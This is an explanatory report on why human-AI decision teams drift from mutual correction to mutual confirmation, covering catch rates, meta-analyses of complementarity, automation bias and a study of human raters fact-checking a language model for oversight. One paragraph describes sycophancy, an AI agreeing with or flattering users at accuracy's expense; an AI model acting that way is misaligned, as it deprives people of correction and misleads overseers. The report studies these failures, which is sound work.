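# Why human and AI teams drift from mutual correction into mutual confirmation

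## What mutual correction is and how it can fade

In human–AI decision-making, a person and an AI system judge the same cases. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that a detection program has marked up, or an editor reviews a language model's fact-checks. Organisations usually keep the person involved because people and machines tend to make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. Research on such pairs began with autopilots and control rooms, well before machine learning, and a recurring worry is that a person who works with a good machine may gradually stop checking it.

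Suppose a clerk at an insurance company reviews an AI's recommendations to pay or refuse claims, and either approves or changes each one. Sometimes the clerk sees that the AI has misread a policy, and sometimes the AI points to a clause that the clerk overlooked. This is *mutual correction*, in which each party notices and repairs some of the other's errors. If the clerk starts mostly clicking "approve" and the AI starts mostly endorsing whatever the clerk writes, it becomes *mutual confirmation*, and their agreement no longer shows that either of them checked the claim.

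Two rates measure how well the clerk corrects the AI. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's errors that the clerk turns into right answers. The *false override rate* is the share of the AI's right answers that the clerk changes to wrong ones. *Overreliance*, following the AI when it is wrong, lowers the catch rate. *Underreliance*, rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right, raises the false override rate.

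### Better than the person, or better than both

*Complementarity* means that the person and the AI perform better together than either does alone. An employer is likely to apply a looser standard and ask only whether staff do better with the AI than without it.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows the gap between the standards by reanalysing seven studies of clinicians working with real or simulated AI. The clinicians were more accurate with the AI than without it in all seven studies, but the pair outperformed the AI alone in only three. In one study, 21 medical professionals reading electrocardiograms scored 59% alone and 66% with a simulated AI, but the AI scored 70% alone. A hospital that compared only the first two figures would count the pairing as a success.

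Campagner and colleagues also define mutual correction formally. "Human correction" holds if, when the pair chooses the person's answer over the AI's, the AI is wrong more often than right. "Algorithmic correction" holds if, when the pair chooses the AI's answer over the person's, the person is wrong more often than right. They prove that a pair that never abandons an answer both parties agree on outperforms both of its members exactly when both conditions hold. Algorithmic correction held in all seven studies, but human correction held only in the three where the pair outperformed both members.

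Complementarity requires the two parties to differ in some useful way. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, trace it to differences in information and capability. For example, a claims clerk may have spoken to the claimant, while the AI may be better at reading eighty pages of policy wording. Hemmer and colleagues add that researchers have rarely observed complementarity in practice. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that, on average, human-AI pairs perform worse than their better member alone.

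### The arithmetic of checking

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *w* the false override rate. The final answer is right in two situations. Either the AI was right and the clerk left its answer alone, which happens on a share *a*(1 − *w*) of all claims, or the AI was wrong and the clerk put it right, which adds a share (1 − *a*)*c*. So:

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

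Subtracting the AI's own score, *a*, leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*, or errors repaired minus right answers spoiled. The pair beats the AI only if this difference is positive, which is the same as requiring:

*c* / *w* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

A better AI makes complementarity harder to reach, even if nothing about the clerk changes. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the clerk has to be more than 9 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 98% of the time, the clerk has to be more than 49 times as likely. A clerk who changes 2% of the right answers would then need to change more than 98% of the wrong ones.

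In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's judgements of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the judgements. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, a ratio of 4.4. If every disagreement had changed the answer, the reviews would have improved an AI that was up to about 81% accurate and made a more accurate one worse.

Campagner and colleagues report counts that allow this calculation for final decisions. Twelve radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They ended with the right answer on 66% of the cases the AI got wrong, a high catch rate, but with the wrong answer on 20% of the cases it got right. The ratio of these two rates was 3.3, below the 4.1 they needed to beat the AI alone, and the pair scored 77%. In a study of colorectal lesions, 21 endoscopists caught only 42% of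 the errors of a real AI tool, but they ended with the wrong answer on just 5.5% of the cases it got right. Their ratio was 7.6. Because the tool's accuracy was 73%, they needed only 2.7, and the pair scored 80%.

The four failures happened because clinicians relied too little on the AI and the AI left few errors for them to repair. Campagner and colleagues call these failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes the person's corrective role, but clinicians in their study wrongly resisted the AI far more often than they wrongly deferred to it. The knee radiologists kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right 238 times, and gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one 21 times. In the other three failures, clinicians also made the first mistake more than five times as often as the second. Every clinician had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which probably made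 deference less likely.

How often people override an AI is different from how well they choose when to override it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual definition of appropriate reliance (accept the AI when it is right, reject it when it is wrong) does not separate the two and can lead to contradictions. A team that outperforms the person alone but not the AI alone seems to rely on the AI too little, yet most of its losses may come from accepting bad advice. The paper therefore measures reliance as the probability that the person sides with the AI when they disagree, and counts the failure to tell good advice from bad as a separate loss. A clerk who reversed 10% of recommendations at random would, on average, reverse 10% of the wrong ones (the catch rate) and 10% of the right ones (the false override rate). If the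 clerk intervened more or less often, still at random, the ratio of the two rates would stay at 1.

The table shows three stages as the clerk's checking fades, first with the AI at its usual accuracy and then on a batch of unfamiliar claims where it is less accurate.

| The clerk | Catch rate | False override rate | Joint accuracy, AI right on 90% | Joint accuracy, AI right on 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
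| Checks | 0.40 | 0.02 | 92.2% | 86.4% |
| Checks less well | 0.15 | 0.02 | 89.7% | 81.4% |
| Always defers | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 80.0% |

Out of 1,000 ordinary claims, the AI gets 900 right. The careful clerk wrongly changes 18 of those and corrects 40 of the 100 errors, for a total of 922. When the catch rate drops to 0.15, the clerk corrects only 15 errors and still wrongly changes 18 claims, so the pair gets 897 right, slightly fewer than the AI alone. If the clerk stops checking altogether, accuracy returns to 90.0%. An employer who tracked only accuracy would see a loss of about two points overall, with a small gain at the last step.

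The cost appears when the AI slips. On the unfamiliar claims the deferring pair falls all the way to 80% with the AI, while the checking pair stays at 86.4%. In general, for each point of accuracy that the AI loses, the pair loses 1 − *w* − *c* points, which is 0.58 for the careful clerk and 1 for the one who defers. Deference costs little while the AI is good and removes the protection when it is not. (The example assumes that the clerk's two rates stay the same on the new claims. They may not: claims that confuse the AI may confuse the clerk as well, or a run of obvious errors may wake the clerk up.)

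The clerk's approval also becomes less informative as the clerk defers more. The AI's answers are right 90% of the time overall, while those the careful clerk lets stand are right 93.6% of the time. That figure falls to 91.2% at a catch rate of 0.15. With full deference it is 90%, so approval provides no information about whether an answer is right.

### Ironies of automation

The classic statement of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, and then leave the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. She argued that automation undermines both jobs.

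Taking over requires skill, and skills deteriorate without use. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one", and has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people need to recall it often to recall it well. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

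She cited laboratory work in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. She wrote that operators will not monitor a system well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for certain decisions, the person who must say which of the computer's decisions to accept has "an impossible task", however attentive they are. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

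In her paper, Bainbridge argued from earlier research and did not measure a decline herself. Her operators might watch a steady panel all night, whereas an insurance clerk makes a decision every few minutes, so her point about unused skill applies to the clerk more directly than her point about vigilance.

Later work also considered the opposite failing. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished *misuse*, or overreliance, from *disuse*, the neglect or underuse of automation, which false alarms commonly cause. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours and run aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate without regard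 for the effect on human performance, leaving operators with whatever tasks remain.

### Three ways for the catch rate to fall

Mutual correction can fade when people pay less attention to checking the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence, and *complacency* is reduced monitoring of a machine that usually works. Researchers long studied the two separately, until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought them into one account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They report that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. For example, a clerk may have to serve a long queue and answer the telephone while also monitoring a machine.

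Cutting back on checks can also be a sensible decision. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who work with AI agents said that repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile. One participant would look at a few functions and carry on without reading the rest of the code, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this trade-off with an AI model as the reviewer. Checking a whole draft took 27 minutes and a missed error lost ten hours, so full checking saved time only when the error rate exceeded 4.5%. The model checked more when the researchers gave it a higher error rate, but this is not direct evidence about people. Human reviewers are also not told the current error rate. A clerk who stops checking because the AI is nearly always right also stops collecting the evidence that would show it getting worse.

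Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so the cost of verifying very accurate output can rise. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves. The required ratio climbs from 9 to 49 just as the errors become harder to find. Designers have tried one remedy called *cognitive forcing*, which adds interface steps that make people think before they can accept the AI's answer.

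*Deskilling* is a decline in what a person can do without the AI after a period of working with it. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and describes how successful automation leads people to rely on the system and lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity. Vu, Haase and colleagues caution that most of this research concerns the control of technical systems, so its findings do not apply directly to office work. Deskilling and complacency both let errors through while the AI is running, so they look alike until it is taken away. A complacent clerk will then still decide well alone, unlike a deskilled one.

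The remaining route is *error correlation*, the degree to which the person and the AI make mistakes on the same cases. An attentive, skilled clerk may still catch few of the AI's mistakes if the same claims mislead them both. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, with groups of three human raters deciding by vote. Without help, the groups were right on 62.5% of all items but only 36.7% of those that Sonnet, an Anthropic model, got wrong. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, people and models scored 0.41. Two different models scored 0.60, so people still added more independent judgment than a second AI would have.

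Assistance made the overlap worse. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their accuracy on the items Sonnet got right rose by 7.3 points, so overall accuracy barely changed. Deference does not fully explain this, because the interface shuffled the candidates and hid their ranking. Yet on a set of items about detecting lies, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but the list included a right one, only 11% of the raters' picks from the list were right. The answer Sonnet ranked highest seems to have been the most plausible to people too. Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison of conditions does not establish cause. They found a low catch rate but did not follow raters over time to see whether it fell.

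The more a person's information overlaps with an AI's, the less the two can gain by working together. In the mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), they can do better together than either would alone only if the AI is strong enough to help the person but not strong enough to replace them. That range of AI strength narrows as the overlap grows.

Some systems try to avoid the problem through *confidence-based routing*, which some papers call hybridization. They use the AI's answer where the AI is confident and send the remaining cases to people. Shi and colleagues calculated that a perfect router, always choosing whichever of Sonnet and the unaided raters was right, would score 78.0%, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But the routing rules they tried averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. With routing, the clerk never sees the AI's confident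 errors and so can't correct them. The clerk can also make mistakes on the cases that do arrive. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the AI's top two answers on low-confidence items raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but gave no significant gain where it was wrong.

### When the AI stops correcting the person

The same formula applies if the clerk writes the decision first and the AI then comments on it. If the clerk alone is right on 85% of claims, and the AI's comments lead the clerk to correct half of the errors but change 2% of the right answers to wrong ones, the pair is right on 90.8%. If the AI agrees with everything, the pair stays at 85%, however capable the AI is.

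*Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Even a clerk who asks a sycophantic AI for a second opinion in good faith gets their own opinion back. Users may not object. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research finding that sycophantic models validate people more often than human judges of the same situations do, and that users prefer and trust these models over less sycophantic ones.

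## When joint work beats either party alone

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the human-AI pairs performed worse than the better of the two working alone.

### What the meta-analysis counted

Vaccaro and colleagues registered their criteria in advance. They searched three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, then followed citations to and from the papers they kept. A paper had to give scores for the people, the AI and the pair, with enough statistics to compare them. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. Many of the experiments tested several versions of an AI or scored performance in several ways, which produced 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

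Some experiments measured accuracy, while others measured error or the quality of a text. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference into *Hedges' g*. This is the gap between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation (how widely they spread), with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

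Pairs scored well above people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They scored below whichever party did better alone, which was the person in some experiments and the AI in others (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the test just described, pairs would score 6.4 points above people alone and 2.3 points below the better party.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. The pair scored higher than either party alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks. The average loss is fairly robust, since it stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single paper was left out. The gain over people alone is less certain, because statistical tests suggested that studies finding such a gain were more likely to be published.

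### Who was better to begin with

Results differed sharply depending on which party did better alone and whether participants had to make a decision (by choosing among fixed options or giving a number) or create something open-ended, such as a text. The table gives Vaccaro and colleagues' estimates of *g*, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiments | Comparisons | Pair against the better party | Pair against people alone |
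|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |
| Deciding | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) |
| Creating | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) |

(Where the person is better alone, the last two columns make the same comparison. They differ slightly because they come from separate statistical models. Models fitted to those experiments alone give 0.39 for both.)

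Pairs usually beat both parties when the person was stronger. When the AI was stronger, people improved most over their unaided scores, but the pairs fell furthest below the AI alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can make such gains simply by always following an AI that is better than they are, which leaves open why anyone should involve them.

The overall average of −0.23 therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose to test. The AI was the stronger party in two thirds of the comparisons.

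The evidence on creative tasks is thin. It rests on 34 comparisons, and their average gain could be due to chance, although the difference between creative and decision tasks probably is not (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

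Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to people and the AI in advance. In one, an AI classified the images for which its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's, and people classified the rest. Together they scored 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients, which raised accuracy to 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote unaided (5.5 compared with 5.8 out of 7).

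Two popular design ideas made no significant difference: explaining the AI's output and displaying its confidence.

### Fake reviews and birds

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, shows how much the person's own ability can matter. It used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) on different tasks. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own, little better than chance, and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. People identifying birds scored 81% on their own and 90% with the AI, well above what either achieved alone.

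Vaccaro and colleagues' proposed explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, so this judgement mattered in almost all of them. Their data do not test the explanation directly.

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so by the joint-accuracy formula, both groups had to be more than 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to improve on the AI alone. To reach 90%, the people identifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. The people reading reviews changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding whether the AI has misjudged it.

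### The referees' objections

Nature Human Behaviour published the referees' reports and the replies in its *Peer Review Information*. The first version, submitted in 2023, covered only 25 papers. In it, Vaccaro and colleagues proposed a new measure, the ratio of the pair's performance to the better party's, and added experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. One referee thought that a single year of papers and a single coding task were too narrow a basis. Another advised cutting the GPT-3 work, playing down the ratio and asking which kinds of experiment produce complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues followed this advice, which led to the comparisons in the table above.

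A third referee raised a problem that the revision did not solve. In areas such as bail decisions and radiology, an algorithm may already be more accurate than people on average. Institutions keep people involved to guard against rare, serious errors, and average performance is a poor measure of that protection. In response, Vaccaro and colleagues added a passage recommending that errors be weighted by their severity. They also argued that the comparison with people alone is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But they did not rescore the experiments. A pair that scores below the AI on average could still be the safer choice if the person catches the worst errors, and the pooled figures do not measure whether people do.

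The revised paper called the gain of human-AI teams over people alone "weak synergy". A referee objected that strong tools such as Google or Word also improve a weaker user's performance, and that synergy should benefit both parties. Vaccaro and colleagues renamed this gain "human augmentation" and kept "synergy" for what this report calls complementarity.

### The same pattern with generative AI

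Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were older kinds of AI that classify or predict. Results seemed to improve, from an average *g* of −0.56 compared with the better party alone in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in papers from 2023, though the 2023 figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The improvement has not carried over to generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature, screened papers and extracted the numbers with little human involvement. They found 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier sample. People with AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

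In this larger sample, dividing the work was also associated with better team results relative to the better party alone. The three earlier experiments were too few to establish this link. It may not be causal, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The agents may also have missed studies or misread statistics, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

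### What shared errors take away

A person with the final say can fail to use good advice. One way around this is to collect both answers and combine them with a statistical rule. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built such a rule for people and image classifiers, using how confident each was. They found that the combination can beat either alone even when one is clearly more accurate, provided that the gap in accuracy stays within a limit. The limit is smaller when the person's confidence and the machine's are more closely correlated.

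Suppose that an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and a person on 800. If their errors are unrelated, the person is right on 80 of the AI's 100 errors, so the team could score at most 98% by choosing between their answers. If the person instead gets half of those 100 cases wrong, the maximum drops to 95%. If the person gets all of them wrong, it drops to 90%, and the person adds nothing. The maximum falls because their errors overlap more, even though neither party's accuracy changes.

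The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because the two made systematically different errors that partly cancelled out.

### Counting the same evidence twice

When people combine an AI's opinion with their own, they may misjudge how much it adds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* mathematically models one such mistake, *correlation neglect*. The people in the model know exactly how reliable they and the AI are, but they treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even though both draw partly on the same evidence.

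If a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, a flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the probability is 83.1%. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on an X-ray, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%, though a doctor who overlooks the correlation will believe it is 83.1%.

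In the model, overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has, and the AI's strength is its precision, meaning how little noise its signal contains. The pair does better than either party alone when the AI's strength is between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the AI's advice makes the person's decisions worse. Above the upper one, the AI does better alone than the person does with its help.

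The table applies the model's formulas to a situation where the person's own information is as precise as the background knowledge available before anyone looks at the case. It gives the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's.

| Share of the AI's information the person already has | Advice helps the person above | AI does better alone above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.41 |
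| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More overlap raises the bottom and lowers the top of the range of AI strength in which the pair beats either party alone. The bottom rises because more of the advice repeats evidence that the person has already counted, so the AI has to be stronger before its advice does more good than harm. The top falls because an AI working alone doesn't count anything twice, so it overtakes the pair at a lower strength. In this example the range disappears at an overlap of 75%, and beyond that the best choice is whichever party is better alone.

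Double counting causes these losses. In the same model, if a person allowed correctly for the overlap, seeing the AI's advice would never hurt, and the AI alone would never outperform the two together. Training or interfaces that helped people tell new information from repeated information would therefore widen the range in which joint work helps. The paper also argues that if an AI improves by drawing more from the same pool of data, its overlap with a given profession stays roughly constant. Better models would then eventually pass the second threshold unless people became better at using them.

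This agrees with the meta-analysis that a much stronger AI does better alone. But the model assumes that people never learn from experience with the AI, and the paper leaves measuring overlap in real occupations to future work.

### Physicians and GPT-4

A well-known medical trial shows that people using an AI may benefit little from its ability. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, while they diagnosed written cases. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

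Those numbers are dated, since far stronger models have replaced GPT-4, but the trial is still a useful example of people gaining almost nothing from a better partner. The scores do not show why. The physicians may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. *From Tool to Teammate*, a follow-up trial with a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration, notes that the original discussion pointed to a lack of skill and experience in prompting.

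Physicians did benefit from AI on a different kind of task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial that ran from late 2023 to April 2024, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage a patient's care. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional resources alone. These questions have no single right answer, so answering them is closer to creating something than to making a decision.

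### Advice and conversation

In many of the pooled experiments, the AI gave a recommendation and the person accepted or rejected it. Conversation may allow more than this. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 71% alone, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 39%. People who could talk with GPT-4o did better than the model alone, and those who talked with the weaker Llama model improved by about 16 percentage points.

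People also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people did worse with it than without it. Overall, they achieved only 21–38% of the gain they would have made if they had always known whether to believe the AI or themselves.

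The two datasets used different questions, models and participants, so the contrast does not prove that conversation made the difference. The physicians who used GPT-4 could also converse with it, yet they gained little.

People's ability to work with an AI was partly separate from their ability to work alone, and the best solo performers were not always the best with an AI. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew worked with it more effectively but were no better at solving problems alone.

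### Reliance within one session

People also differ in how readily they follow bad advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked 316 people to spend 20 minutes on logic puzzles about which medicine to give to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one the remaining 20%. They measured overreliance as how often participants gave the AI's answer when it was not the best, and split participants into a more overreliant half and a less overreliant half.

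Swaroop and colleagues divided people into two halves by how much they overrelied on the AI. Only the less overreliant half outperformed both the AI and people working without it. This follows partly from the definition of overreliance, since copying bad answers lowers accuracy. But the result largely held when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on their last ten, with one comparison falling just short of significance (p = 0.06). The half a person belonged to in the first ten minutes also predicted their half in the last ten, with or without time pressure.

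The same people kept overrelying more than others, which is some evidence against rapid drift. The evidence is limited because everyone's overreliance could have risen together. Among people who saw the AI's recommendation before answering, overreliance was 41% without a timer and 59% with one. In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. Once they had worked with a timer, they kept working in much the same way without it.

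Twenty minutes is also very short compared with a job. Nearly all the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis were single sessions, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not record session length as a possible influence on the results. In their later analysis, they warn that their estimates do not establish longer-term effects, such as whether people keep their skills. The pooled averages describe how people perform when they first work with an AI, and would not show whether they catch a smaller share of errors after months of working with it. The 2024 sample also ends in June 2023, so every system in it predates 2025, and the newer sample includes only peer-reviewed papers, which appear well after the models they test. More recent experiments on overseeing AI, such as checking a language model's factual claims, fill part of the gap in coverage of newer systems.

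## Fact-checkers rating a language model's claims

Companies that build language models pay people to rate what the models write. A common training method uses these ratings to teach a model to produce the kinds of answers that raters score highly. If raters miss false statements, training rewards the model for sounding right. Developers also use ratings to evaluate finished models and to monitor them in use. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested at Google DeepMind whether people and an AI could do this work better together, and reported the results in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They returned to the same pool of raters several times, so their study also gives some evidence about change over time.

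In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) said the team chose fact-checking because it is a real safety problem, people already find it hard, and its answers are more objective than judgments of quality or preference. The raters were less accurate than the AI, and the AI was less accurate than expert fact-checkers.

Some people doubt that human raters will be needed for long. In a post about the project, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) argued that people will have to keep confirming that AI systems act on human values. A commenter replied that a capable AI could predict what a committee of people would say, making the committee unnecessary. Bridgers and colleagues answered that someone would still have to check the predictions. This dispute is about values, but the truth of a sentence about algae does not depend on who judges it, so the case for human fact-checkers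 rests more on whether they catch errors that the AI misses.

### How the AI rater works

The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical claim might be that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

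The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, that the team trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims and searched the web for evidence for and against each one. It then selected word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

The AI repeated this process 50 times for each sentence. A program discarded attempts with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of attempts that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 attempts ended in "accurate" and 13 in "inaccurate", the rating would be "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. This confidence was fairly well *calibrated*, meaning it roughly matched how often the AI was right.

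### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

In the first wave, 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, rated the sentences without help from the AI. They could search the web, but the team had not selected them for skill at fact-checking. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority vote on each sentence raised this to 80.6%, still below the AI's 87.7%. Earlier experiments suggest that when the AI is this much better than people, the two working together usually do worse than the AI alone.

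Jain and colleagues then applied confidence-based routing. They kept the AI's rating wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the people's majority vote on the remaining 280 sentences. The AI was right on about 169 of those 280 (60.5%), and the people were right on about 200 (71.3%). Using the people's votes therefore added about 30 right answers out of 1,918, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

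The joint-accuracy formula shows that routing helped by picking out sentences on which people's existing ability to check was enough. To improve on the AI's ratings across all the sentences, people reviewing them would have to be about 7 times as likely to change a wrong rating as a right one. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they needed to be only 1.5 times as likely.

The AI made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people rated. The other 125 or so were in sentences where the AI was confident, which no person reviewed. Even perfect raters would therefore have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%.

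Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. But the result does not depend on that exact number, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

### Ten ways to show the AI's work

The team next tested whether the AI could help people on the sentences where it was weaker than they were. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw those results and the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and the last saw a debate. Raters saw on-screen warnings that the AI's information could be misleading.

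Only search results with evidence gave a significant improvement, from 67.3% to 73.3% for individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences. The table splits the results by whether the AI's verdict was right.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
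| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. The 71.3% in the table describes individual raters on part of the 280 sentences, and matches the earlier majority-vote figure by coincidence.)

Evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but it lowered the share of the AI's errors that raters caught by about 16 percentage points. Raters were relying on the AI too much, but an employer who compared only overall accuracy (69.8% with 67.3%) would have no reason to suspect it.

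Raters also overrelied on the AI when they saw its verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. With the verdict alone, they did somewhat worse where the AI was wrong, but the drop could be due to chance.

Evidence did no harm, possibly because the AI can draw a wrong conclusion from good sources. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by the AI's verdict, not by the quality of its evidence, so some "wrong" cases may have come with useful quotations. Evidence also leaves the rater to draw the conclusion, so it may act as a form of cognitive forcing.

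In the debate display, raters saw two full fact-checks of the same sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The team chose the best-scoring fact-check for each side from the AI's 50 attempts. Raters were 64.9% accurate, slightly but not significantly below raters without help. The debate didn't help them when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong, so it avoided overreliance. Raters may have ignored it. It had about twice as much text as the next longest display, and the team had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

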